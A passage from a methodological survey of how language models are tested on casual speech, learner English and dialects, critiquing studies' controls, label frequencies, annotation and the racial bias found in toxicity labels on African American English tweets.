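| Prepared speech | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Casual speech without the fillers | 6.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Casual speech turned back into written English | 6.6 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech compressed into textbook style | 26.3 | 14.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
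| Original with fillers added | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Original without capitals and punctuation | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Original with numbers as words | 0.5 | 5.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Original with fewer articles and prepositions | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Over all six tests, casual speech lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and prepared speech by 2.5. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the casual register as a whole, to its disfluencies, and to changes in the order of the question's parts. Adding fillers to the original text was enough to lower scores, but removing them from the casual version did not raise them, so fillers can't be the only cause. Putting the question before the facts lowered scores on the three mathematics tests by about 2 points. Scores were far lower on the compressed version, which also tended to put the question first, but an automatic check found that the question's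 meaning had changed in 27% of these rewrites.

The researchers list four changes as harmless: writing numbers as words, dropping articles and prepositions, removing capitals and punctuation, and switching to prepared speech. Their results clearly support this for articles and prepositions and, outside programming, for numbers. But removing capitals and punctuation lowered programming scores by 4.5 points, and prepared speech lowered scores on one of the mathematics tests by 5.4 points. Replacing words with homophones made almost no difference, though the program replaced at most three words per question. The smallest losses mean little, since scoring the same question twice changed 7.5% of the answers.

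One row of the results gives reason to doubt that the casual register itself causes most of the loss in accuracy. When the small model turned casual speech back into written English, the problems averaged 47 words, close to the original 41. Miguel's problem then began "If Miguel uses two pads of paper every week", which is neither casual nor hard to read. Yet accuracy on GSM8K was no better than with the casual version. The first rewrite may have lost or blurred information that the second could not restore, or the second may have introduced new faults. Having the same model reword the original directly in written English would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

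Hu and colleagues also examined 20 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in the original version but not in the casual one. None of the errors was in arithmetic. In 11 cases, the model misread or dropped a fact. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have been played 356 and 135 times, so they have (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 plays left. In the casual version, the model applied the limit to both DVDs together and got 1,000 − 356 − 135 = 509. If the run-on sentence made it unclear what the limit applied to, some people would make the same mistake, but the study has no human scores.

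In three of the 20 cases, the rewrite changed the meaning but still passed the automatic check. The check is weak because the same small model did both the rewriting and the checking.

Reasoning at length helped much more with typing errors than with casual speech. Replacing random letters lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 7.3 points with its reasoning mode off, but did not lower it with the mode on. Casual speech lowered the score by 6.4 points with reasoning off and 5.5 points, or nine of 164 problems, with it on. A model can often work out a misspelled word from its context, but it can't reliably recover a fact missing from the question by reasoning.

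### Writing styles of imagined people

Another approach is to describe a person to a language model and have it write as that person would. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 short character descriptions with 12 attributes, such as "elderly" or a particular native language, to make 1,200 personas. A Gemma model then rewrote three tests in the style of each persona: CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) and DS-1000 (data science programming tasks).

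Ten open models answered the questions. Average scores for the best and worst quarters of personas differed by 20% on CoQA, 11% on CosmosQA and 28% on DS-1000. The paper's charts show that these are relative differences, although its text describes them as percentage points. Qwen3 32B's score, for example, fell from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000.

Truong and colleagues chose the best and worst personas by their scores, which guarantees some gap even if style has no effect. Whether different models had trouble with the same personas is more informative. They did on CoQA, where the average correlation between models was 0.84, and to some extent on DS-1000 (0.44). On CosmosQA the correlation was only 0.07, so much of that gap may be chance. The agreement on CoQA does not prove that style was the cause, because all ten models read the same rewrites, and a rewrite that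 lost a fact could lower all their scores.

A language model checked whether each rewritten passage still supported the answers, but a passage could stay in the test if it supported 75% of them. The check can also miss changes to facts that no question covers. In one CoQA story, a neighbour keeps bringing the narrator meals, and the narrator protests, "I can hardly do dishes in return", meaning she can't cook for the neighbour. The rewrite changes this to "I couldn't even do the dishes", which is about washing up.

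The study controlled for rewording by comparing each persona's version with one that the same model wrote in standard American English. But the control was more formal than the original test. By a standard readability formula, the CoQA control was at a twelfth-grade level, the original at about a ninth-grade level, and the rewrites for the worst personas at an eighth-grade level. A lower score than on the control is therefore not necessarily a lower score than on the original test.

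Nine of the 14 personas that consistently did worst had the attribute "less than high school-educated". The rewrites are a language model's imitation of how such people write, so this result does not show that models serve people with little schooling worse. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), which also used a model to change the style of prompts, people rated real prompts 4.37 out of 5 for realism and the rewritten ones 3.84.

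### Two changes at once

Real messages often depart from edited English in several ways at once. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions in the style of people learning English, added typing errors to the originals, and combined the two changes. They used Lee and colleagues' converter with settings for eight first languages, and tested four models on six tests. The same design would work for casual wording, although learner English is not a register.

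They describe how the two changes combine with an interaction score:

δ = (L_style + L_typos) − L_both,

where each L is the loss compared with the original questions. If δ is zero, the losses simply add up. If it is positive, the interaction is subadditive, which means that both changes together cost less than the sum of their separate losses. If it is negative, they cost more, and the interaction is superadditive.

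Here are Qwen2.5-7B's results on GSM8K with the Russian setting and the highest rate of typing errors:

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 87.2 | |
| Learner style | 63.6 | 23.6 |
| Typing errors | 68.1 | 19.1 |
| Both | 47.8 | 39.4 |

The separate losses add up to 42.7 points, so δ = 42.7 − 39.4 = 3.3, and the interaction is subadditive.

Some subadditivity (a combined drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops) is expected even when neither change affects how the model handles the other, because a question the model already misses in the learner style can't be missed again when typing errors are added. The model kept 73% of its original score with the learner style and 78% with typing errors. If the two changes acted independently, it would keep about 57% with both, for a score of 49.7. Its actual score was slightly lower, so the subadditivity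 doesn't mean that the model coped unusually well with the combination.

Most average interactions were small, and GSM8K's was close to zero. On MMLU, the interaction was 11 points for Llama 3 8B but at most 1.3 for the other three models. In AlpacaFarm, where a model judge compares answers with a reference, the interaction was slightly superadditive.

More seriously, many rewrites no longer contained the original question. Members of the research team compared a sample with the originals and found that only 60% to 73% of the learner-style versions, depending on the first language, kept both the meaning and the key information. With typing errors alone, the share fell from 88% at the lowest error rate to 63% at the highest. Liu and colleagues report these figures but did not remove the faulty items from the main test. GPT-5.2's losses of 9 to 25 points on GSM8K in the learner style could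 therefore come largely from questions that had become unanswerable. The faulty rewrites also strengthen the suspicion that similar faults caused Gemini 2.5 Pro's below-chance score on Lee and colleagues' beginner versions of WinoGrande.

### Where an email assistant fails

The studies above score only the final answer. When an assistant has to find information or take actions, the step at which it fails also matters. Chen, Dutt and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks in *Lost in the Request* (October 2026). In EnronQA, the system answers questions about a person's emails, which it must first find. In ToolTalk and WorkBench, the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools to carry out requests, such as sending or deleting an email.

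GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the requests in ten styles, including four neutral rewordings that served as controls. Language models tend to reuse the same opening when they rewrite many requests, so for the other six styles the researchers generated six candidates for each rewrite and favoured the one with the least-used opening. They also converted the requests into four dialects with Multi-VALUE at its highest density, as a deliberate worst case.

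The table shows GPT-5.6 Terra's original scores in percent and the changes in points for most of the versions.

| Version | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Direct (neutral) | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Concise (neutral) | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
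| Long-winded | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Grammatical slips | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Indirect requests lowered scores most consistently, and casual ones lowered them very little. On ToolTalk, grammatical slips lowered the score by 9.3 points, but concise wording, a neutral rewording, lowered it by 9.0. Because these losses are so similar and the test has only 50 conversations, the loss from slips may have little to do with grammar.

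With BM25, a search program that matches words, long-winded requests lowered accuracy on EnronQA by 26 points, and the right email appeared among the top five search results 28 points less often. With SPLADE, a search program that learned which terms are relevant, retrieval barely changed and accuracy fell by only 3 points. A developer who saw only the accuracy score with BM25 might have replaced the language model instead of the search program.

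With SPLADE, the dialect versions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points but retrieval by only 0.9, so most of that loss probably arose when the model read the request and the emails. Grammatical slips hardly affected retrieval either. With indirect requests, retrieval fell by 1.8 points and accuracy by 3.2, so worse retrieval may explain a good part of the loss, although Chen and colleagues conclude that most of it arose in reading too.

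When agents failed, they mostly did too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions that the agent took fell by 11.3 points with indirect requests, 10.3 with formal ones and 5.9 with grammatical slips, while wrong actions did not increase significantly. On WorkBench, the agent took no action at all in 12.2% of the formal tasks, compared with 0.4% of the originals, and it made *fewer* unwanted changes. Making the agent more cautious would therefore be the wrong response to its lower score. (The researchers report this breakdown for styles but not for dialects.)

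The rewriting may have caused some of the omitted actions. The published instructions for formal rewrites suggest openings such as "Could you please confirm", which suit a question but could turn an order into a request for information. Indirect rewrites of WorkBench requests often lost the detail that identified which email to change, and only 64 of 90 passed the checks. The results still list 90 tasks for that style. If they include the 26 rejected requests, those could account for the whole 10.7-point loss.

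Measures of single steps can also mislead. On WorkBench, casual requests lowered the match between the agent's actions and the reference actions by 14.8 points, but the agent still completed almost as many tasks as before.

### Controls for a register test

A register test also needs a rewording that keeps the original register, because any rewording can change a score. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with four well-written translation prompts and with versions of them that had casual wording, misspellings and other changes. The choice among the four clean prompts affected translation quality more than most of the realistic errors did. For one prompt, the casual versions tended to do slightly better than the original.

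The versions also need to be of similar length. In Chen and colleagues' study, BM25 found the right email for 96% of the long-winded requests with the least padding, but for only 45% of those with the most. (These figures cover questions for which it had found the email from the original request.)

Anyone who changes the register of a test has to check that the rewrite kept every fact, and should compare meanings instead of words. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports tests of eight models on 400 real cases in six patient registers. Keyword counts suggested that register caused an information loss of 6.85 points, but a comparison of meanings found no such effect. Register also had no substantive effect on diagnostic accuracy.

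The four main studies had these controls to different degrees:

| Study | Rewording in the same register | Matched length | Check for lost facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Only partly, by adding fillers to the original | By the model that did the rewriting, with 20 errors checked by hand |
| Truong and colleagues | Yes, but more formal than the original | No | By language models, with some lost answers allowed |
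| Liu and colleagues | No | No | By people on a sample, but faulty items stayed in |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, four neutral styles | No | By a language model, with 120 rewrites checked by two authors |

Hu and colleagues could easily have controlled for length by having their rewriting model expand each original question to about 69 words of plain written English. If accuracy had fallen by 4.6 points on that version too, there would be little reason to blame the casual register.

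## Testing on text that dialect speakers wrote or said

Natural text is what speakers write or say for their own purposes, such as reviews, forum comments or conversation. They aren't trying to demonstrate a dialect, and nobody decides in advance how many dialect features the text will contain. A linguist coded 500 turns of African American English (AAE) conversation for De Timmerman and colleagues and found a missing form of "to be" in 32, habitual *be* in 14 and multiple negation in 12. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based converter, does not aim for such rates. According to Pan and colleagues, it gives uncommon features extra weight to stress-test models.

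Natural speech also contains habits that a grammar converter would miss. For the dataset *MD3*, Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) recorded people in India, Nigeria and the United States playing guessing games. The Indian players used "done" 219 times to confirm that they had understood or finished, while the American players used it that way once.

The drawback is that no item has a matching version in the standard variety. Tran and colleagues point out that earlier collections of Vietnamese dialect text cannot be used to measure how much a dialect lowers accuracy, because they lack several dialect versions of the same labelled item. A sample of Indian reviews and a sample of American ones will differ in who the reviewers are, what they review, how much they write and how often they complain, and any of these differences can change a model's score.

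### A gap that comes only from negative reviews

Suppose a program sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. It gets 95% of positive reviews and 75% of negative ones right, and these rates are the same in dialects A and B. A researcher collects 1,000 reviews in each dialect, but the speakers of B in the sample complain more:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reviews | 800 (760 right) | 400 (380 right) |
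| Negative reviews | 200 (150 right) | 600 (450 right) |
| Accuracy | 91% | 83% |

The program has no trouble with dialect B, yet it scores 8 points lower there. To remove the gap, the researcher can weight the reviews in B so that they have the same mix of labels as those in A. Each positive review then counts 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 times, and each negative one 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 times. The weighted number of correct answers is

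2 × 380 + 1/3 × 450 = 910,

which is 91% of 1,000, the same as for dialect A.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The weighted sample is equivalent to about 600 unweighted items by a common measure, (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 1,667. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would also have exposed the problem, without any weights.

Many researchers report macro-averaged F1 instead of accuracy. This is the unweighted average of each label's F1, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It does not remove the problem, because each label's F1 still depends on how common the label is. In the example, macro F1 is 0.86 for dialect A and 0.83 for dialect B.

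The same weighting works for topic or length, provided that the researcher recorded them and that every topic occurs in both samples.

### Deciding which dialect a text belongs to

Before comparing dialects, researchers have to decide which dialect each text belongs to. The easiest way is to go by location. For *BESSTIE*, a benchmark of Australian, Indian and British English, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Google reviews of places in each country's cities, leaving out tourist attractions to avoid reviews by visitors. They also collected Reddit comments from forums about each country. An earlier paper from the project, *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), notes that not everyone who posts a review in Australia uses Australian English. For example, an Indian student's review of a café in Melbourne would be labelled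 Australian English even if it was written in Indian English.

Srirag and colleagues asked an Indian and a British annotator to identify the variety of 300 of these texts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement with the original labels, which were based on location or forum, was 0.41 for the Indian annotator and 0.34 for the British one. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.26. The researchers conclude that the texts represent the three varieties well. The results support this better for Indian English, which the annotators agreed on most often, than for the other two varieties, which they had trouble telling apart. A text by an Australian that contains nothing distinctively Australian tests very little about the dialect.

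In 2016, Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor used location in a more elaborate way to build a statistical model of AAE on Twitter. They matched tweets that carried a location with census figures for the neighbourhood, and the model learned which words were typical of neighbourhoods with many African American residents. It could then estimate how strongly any tweet's vocabulary was associated with those neighbourhoods. Nobody has to label tweets by hand, but not everyone who tweets from these neighbourhoods is African American, and not all African Americans tweet in AAE. The model can also learn words that reflect local topics. The classifier that Deas and colleagues ran on pretraining data made a similar error when it mistook lists of rappers' names for AAE.

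When speakers describe their own language background, researchers don't have to guess their dialect from their location. MD3's Indian players described themselves as native speakers of Telugu with high proficiency in English, and the American players as native English speakers born in the western United States. But the resulting groups can be narrower or broader than their dialect labels suggest. All the Indian players were recruited in Hyderabad, and native speakers of Hindi or Tamil may well use different features in their English. The "US English" group includes some speakers of AAE.

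Classifiers can label far more text than people can, but less reliably. In *DiaLLM* (2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues trained one on BESSTIE to tell the three varieties apart, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.77. Even a higher score would not prove that a classifier had learned dialect, because names of places or film stars can reveal the country. Eisenstein and colleagues restricted their players to fixed prompts partly to reduce this problem. General-purpose language models are also unreliable. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models on identifying which of nine national varieties each dialogue was in. None reached 70% accuracy or got half of the Canadian dialogues right, and they tended to label other varieties as American or British.

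Linguists can instead mark the individual dialect features that a model faces in each text. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) uses a linguist's coding of 10 features in 100 transcripts of Indian English, but notes that many of these features occur in other dialects. Coding by hand is too slow for large collections, and automatic coding can miss features or report ones that are not there. In De Timmerman and colleagues' comparison, an older program trained to detect AAE features found about 70% of the cases. With one set of instructions, GPT-4.1 mini found 92%, but about half of its detections were wrong. If researchers keep only texts with marked features, the density of dialect is again too high, and they lose one of the main advantages of natural text.

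### Sentiment and sarcasm in three national varieties

BESSTIE contains 12,602 texts. People from each country labelled them as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. Srirag and colleagues kept only reviews with two or four stars, because a small model scored 0.96 on reviews with one or five stars but only 0.79 on these. They then fine-tuned nine models, from BERT to Qwen2.5 72B, on each variety. The scores are macro F1, averaged over the nine models, for tests on the same variety as the training data:

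| | Australian | Indian | British |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google reviews | 1,346 | 2,342 | 2,582 |
| Share positive | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Sentiment score | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Reddit comments | 2,505 | 2,395 | 1,432 |
| Share positive | 32% | 25% | 12% |
| Sentiment score | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Share sarcastic | 42% | 13% | 22% |
| Sarcasm score | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The models did worst on Indian English in all three tests. Each model had trained on the variety it was tested on, so these are all home scores in Calderon and colleagues' terms. The gaps therefore show that the Indian text was harder for models trained on Indian text, but they don't measure how much performance a model loses when it moves from one variety to another.

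Label frequency could explain the sarcasm gap by itself. Given the shares of sarcasm in the table, a detector that caught 55% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged 30% of the others in every variety would have a macro F1 of 0.63 for Australian, 0.55 for Indian and 0.59 for British comments. These scores are almost the same as the published averages, so the averages can be explained without any special difficulty with Indian sarcasm. The two rates were chosen to fit the averages and don't describe what the models did. The researchers could settle the question by reporting how often the models caught sarcasm and how often they raised false alarms in each variety.

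The gap on Google reviews needs another explanation, because the shares of positive reviews are nearly equal. Length may contribute, since the Indian reviews average 44 words, compared with 64 for the Australian and 72 for the British ones. Some training runs probably also failed. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.45 on the reviews, close to the roughly 0.43 that a model would score by calling every review positive, while a multilingual DistilBERT with 134 million parameters averaged 0.86. No model can have called every Australian review positive, because the other eight would then have needed practically perfect scores to reach the average of 0.94. Any such failures must therefore have lowered the Indian or British averages.

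A later result also suggests that the low Indian scores are due more to those models than to Indian English. Painter and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B further on 18 varieties of English and on general instructions, and it scored 90.2% on BESSTIE's sentiment task. With an Indian score of 64%, it could not have averaged more than 88%, even with perfect scores on the Australian and British text.

Srirag and colleagues looked for dialect features in texts that their best model, Mistral Small, had misclassified. They found 97 features in 90 Indian texts, but only 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. They infer that dialect features make Indian English hard for the model. But they did not count features in the texts that the model classified correctly. If those contain just as many, the features did not cause the errors. Some of the features are also common in casual writing everywhere,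 such as the missing "I" in "can't wait for animal park man".

### A guessing game in four versions

*Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2024) combines natural conversation with conversion, which partly separates dialect from content. Its benchmark, M-MD3, uses the word game from MD3, in which one player describes a word without saying it or any of five related words, and the other guesses it. The researchers kept the games where the guesser succeeded, cut each one off at the point where the guesser names the word, and hid the word. A model has to fill in the hidden word, either freely (prediction) or by choosing from a list of all the hidden words in the collection (selection).

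The benchmark has 414 American and 212 Indian conversations. Srirag and colleagues also used Multi-VALUE to convert the American conversations into Indian English, and had GPT-4 "normalise" the Indian ones by removing dialect and exaggeration. The table shows accuracy in percent without fine-tuning:

| Conversations | Test items | GPT-4, prediction | GPT-4, selection | Llama 3 70B, prediction | Llama 3 70B, selection |
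| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 311 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| American, converted | 250 | 60.0 | 74.4 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Indian | 160 | 45.6 | 72.5 | 43.8 | 56.9 |
| Indian, normalised | 131 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 45.8 | 60.3 |

Normalising the Indian English conversations raised GPT-4's prediction accuracy by only 0.2 points, though the gap was 22 points. Conversion in the other direction lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, about a third of the gap. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what the players talked about and how they gave their clues, rather than from Indian English itself.

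There are good reasons to expect such a difference. All the players shared a pool of words that Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge probably favours Western names. Indian pairs solved 77.5% of their word prompts, compared with 83.7% for American pairs. The Indian conversations in M-MD3 are also longer, averaging 6.8 turns instead of 4.1. In one of them, the players reach "Ryan Reynolds" through a brand of pen they had used at school. A model could interpret every sentence correctly and still miss the answer because it lacks information about the pen brand.

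The test includes only conversations that human guessers said they had solved, and some of the clues are poor. For "Atlantic Ocean", an Indian player gave the clue "Towards the bottom of India", which describes the Indian Ocean. The model answered "Kanyakumari", a town at India's southern tip, and was marked wrong.

When GPT-4 selected from a list of candidates, normalising the text raised its score by 4.6 points, closing most of the 6.3-point gap. This fits the idea that the list removes much of the difficulty with cultural references but not the difficulty with dialect. However, the samples are so small that the gap could be due to chance.

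The converted versions are also imperfect controls. GPT-4 sometimes improved the clues as well as standardising them. In one game, a player asks "what will be there in the water?", which GPT-4 changed to a question about "the creatures in the water", a stronger hint. Multi-VALUE sometimes made clues worse, with phrases such as "letting are seeing". GPT-3.5's accuracy in selection was 47.5% on real Indian conversations but only 31.6% on converted American ones, so at least for this model the artificial dialect was harder than the real one.

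Srirag and colleagues also left out conversations that the converters could not handle, so each version contains a different set of conversations. Scoring the models on the originals of the 131 normalised conversations would have shown how much of each change in score came from dropping the other 29.

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap in selection. After training on Indian conversations, Llama 3 got 74.4% right, compared with 74.6% for a version trained and tested on American ones. The Indian training set had only 31 conversations, so the model more likely learned how the game works and what kinds of words to expect than the dialect itself. A gap of 10.9 points remained in prediction.

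### 281 varieties in one benchmark

BESSTIE and M-MD3 each compare two or three national varieties of one language. DialectBench, released in 2024, covers ten tasks and 281 varieties, which it groups into 40 clusters, each containing a standard language and its close relatives, such as Standard Arabic and the regional dialects of Arabic. Most of DialectBench comes from existing datasets, so the kind of text depends on the task.

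Sentiment analysis uses text that speakers wrote themselves, including Arabic posts and reviews. Topic classification and reading comprehension use the same passages translated into many languages and varieties. This avoids differences in topic, but the passages are translated encyclopedia, travel and news text rather than what speakers would write themselves. For natural language inference, the builders made a new test by translation. In one question-answering task, speakers of different dialects read existing questions aloud, so the recordings capture their pronunciation but not their own wording. Depending on the task, a low score can therefore reflect difficulty with the dialect, a poor translation or a difference in content.

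To measure gaps, the builders chose a representative for each cluster, usually the variety with the most data and speakers, and compared the other varieties with it. The representative can change from task to task because not every variety has data for every task. Coverage depends on which datasets already existed. Srirag and colleagues point out, for instance, that the sentiment task has no English dialects. Comparing dialects' averages over tasks may therefore mean comparing one dialect's scores in parsing and translation with another's in topic classification.

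The original scores are mainly of historical interest because they come largely from mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual models that are now about seven years old. But they still show that a gap between varieties can grow even when every variety's score improves. The gaps were larger after models were fine-tuned on each variety's own data than without such training, because some varieties had much more data than others.

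Researchers have since tested newer models on parts of the benchmark. In the English dialect identification task, a model labels a text as British, American or general English. Painter and colleagues report that, before any dialect training, Gemma 3 4B scored 59.4%, Qwen3 8B 56.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 38.9%. In *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2025) found that large language models did very well on dialect reading comprehension but had more trouble following instructions for labelling parts of speech. Small changes in the prompt could also affect the results greatly. A model may therefore score low on part-of-speech labelling because it misunderstood the instructions rather than the dialect.

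### Recorded speech and what transcripts leave out

For AAE, much of the natural text in model tests comes from social media or hip hop lyrics, which are often stylised. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) is a public archive of interviews, with recordings and time-aligned transcripts of ordinary conversation. De Timmerman and colleagues drew their excerpts from it. The speakers come from places including Detroit, Atlanta, Rochester and Washington, D.C., and were born between 1888 and 2005, so researchers can compare regions and generations.

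The 48 interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues selected contain about 354,000 words and other tokens. They have no questions with fixed answers, so researchers can't use them to score a model's accuracy in mathematics or reading comprehension. They are better suited to testing whether a model detects dialect features or can continue a conversation. An interview about someone's life also differs in register from a request to a chatbot.

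When a test uses recorded speech, a text model receives only the transcript. The stress in "She BEEN married" is lost unless the transcriber marks it. A transcriber who expects standard English may also hear "she singing" as "she's singing", since the two sound almost the same, and so remove an example of the missing copula from the data. AAE speakers may pronounce "walked" like "walk", and a transcriber who writes "walk" makes a difference in pronunciation look like one in grammar.

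Even trained transcribers can mishear a dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which court reporters transcribed AAE far less accurately than their certification requires. For MD3, Eisenstein and colleagues almost always used transcribers from the speakers' own country and had a second person review each transcript.

Many voice assistants rely on automatic transcription, which can add errors. A test that uses careful human transcripts leaves these errors out, so it can make a system look more robust than it is for people who speak to it. A small version of the speech recogniser Whisper got 22.3% of words wrong in MD3's American recordings, 33.2% in the Indian ones and 38.6% in the Nigerian ones. Dialect may not explain the whole difference, because the American recordings had less background noise and possibly better microphones.

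## Checking who labelled the dialect text

When researchers convert or rewrite an existing test, they can keep its answers. For natural text, they usually have to ask people for labels, and annotators who don't know the dialect may misread it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts in African American English (AAE) are offensive. The annotators mark all 100, but they also mark 90 harmless posts, for a total of 190. Here is how a classifier that copies the annotators would compare with one that is always right:

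| Classifier | Posts flagged | Score against the labels | Actually right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the annotators | 190 | 100% | 91% |
| Always right | 100 | 91% | 100% |

The worse classifier, which copies the annotators, gets the perfect score. If the annotators made no mistakes on posts in standard English, the better classifier would also seem to have a dialect gap of 9 points, and the worse one would seem to have none. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags, doesn't reveal the problem either. Measured against the annotators' labels, it is 0% for the worse classifier, which actually flags 90 of the 900 harmless posts (10%).

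### Toxicity labels on tweets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this problem in two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. One, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The other, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". The researchers estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, using the model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from the locations of tweets. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

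They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on unseen tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the 2017 classifier labelled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "White-aligned" English. For the "abusive" label in the 2018 collection, the corresponding rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Overall accuracy on the 2017 collection, by contrast, was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). The classifier could do well on AAE by flagging nearly everything, because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets as toxic. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that 97% of the AAE tweets in their test portion of this collection had that label, and only 49 did not. The 46.3% was therefore probably calculated from a few dozen tweets. Xia and colleagues also argue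 that such false positive rates are lower bounds, because some of the tweets labelled toxic are harmless too. This is true if the classifier flags those tweets more often than it flags harmless tweets that were labelled correctly, as the copying classifier does in the example above.

None of this proves that the labels were wrong, since the AAE tweets in these collections might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which different groups of crowdworkers labelled the same tweets with different information about the writer. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets:

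| What the workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt to consider the writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them.

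The experiment shows that the labels depended on what the workers knew about the writer, but it is weaker evidence that the new labels were more accurate. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. They did not compare the workers' answers with those of AAE speakers, and some workers may have excused tweets that AAE speakers would find offensive.

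Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the comparison to five collections, including the same two. They trained a simple classifier on each one and applied it to tweets by people whose language Blodgett's model associated strongly with either Black or white neighbourhoods. Here are the shares of tweets that the classifiers put into one class from each collection:

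| Collection | Who labelled it | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 2016 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2017 | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2017 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 2018 | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

A classifier trained on the activists' labels also flagged Black-aligned tweets about twice as often. Annotators who know a great deal about racism may not know AAE.

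Nobody had labelled the tweets in this comparison for abuse, so some of the difference could be real. The makers of several collections had searched for tweets with particular words, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that this produced an unusual sample of AAE. To compare more similar tweets, they looked only at those containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. The classifier from the crowdworkers' 2017 collection flagged almost all of these tweets in both groups. It called 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones hate speech and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones. This affected AAE speakers more because they used the word about fifteen times as often, mostly in ways that Davidson and colleagues consider harmless.

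### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked whether annotators' beliefs predict their labels. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race, free speech and "correct" English.

According to the abstract, people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the effect was very small. In the first study, these scores correlated at 0.09 with ratings of AAE posts as racist, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation, and did not correlate significantly with ratings of them as offensive. The scores had a much stronger correlation, −0.51, with ratings of posts with anti-Black content as offensive. In the second study, where the AAE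 posts could also contain swear words and slurs, conservative participants rated them as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did.

Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. The first study's five AAE posts contained no vulgar words, so there was little to disagree about. Slurs may divide people more. In another dataset, *Variationist* (2024) found a weaker link between the "-a" form of the n-word and the label "hateful" among Black annotators than among most other groups. Sap and colleagues recorded participants' race but not whether they spoke AAE, and many Black Americans do not speak it.

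### Swear words or grammar

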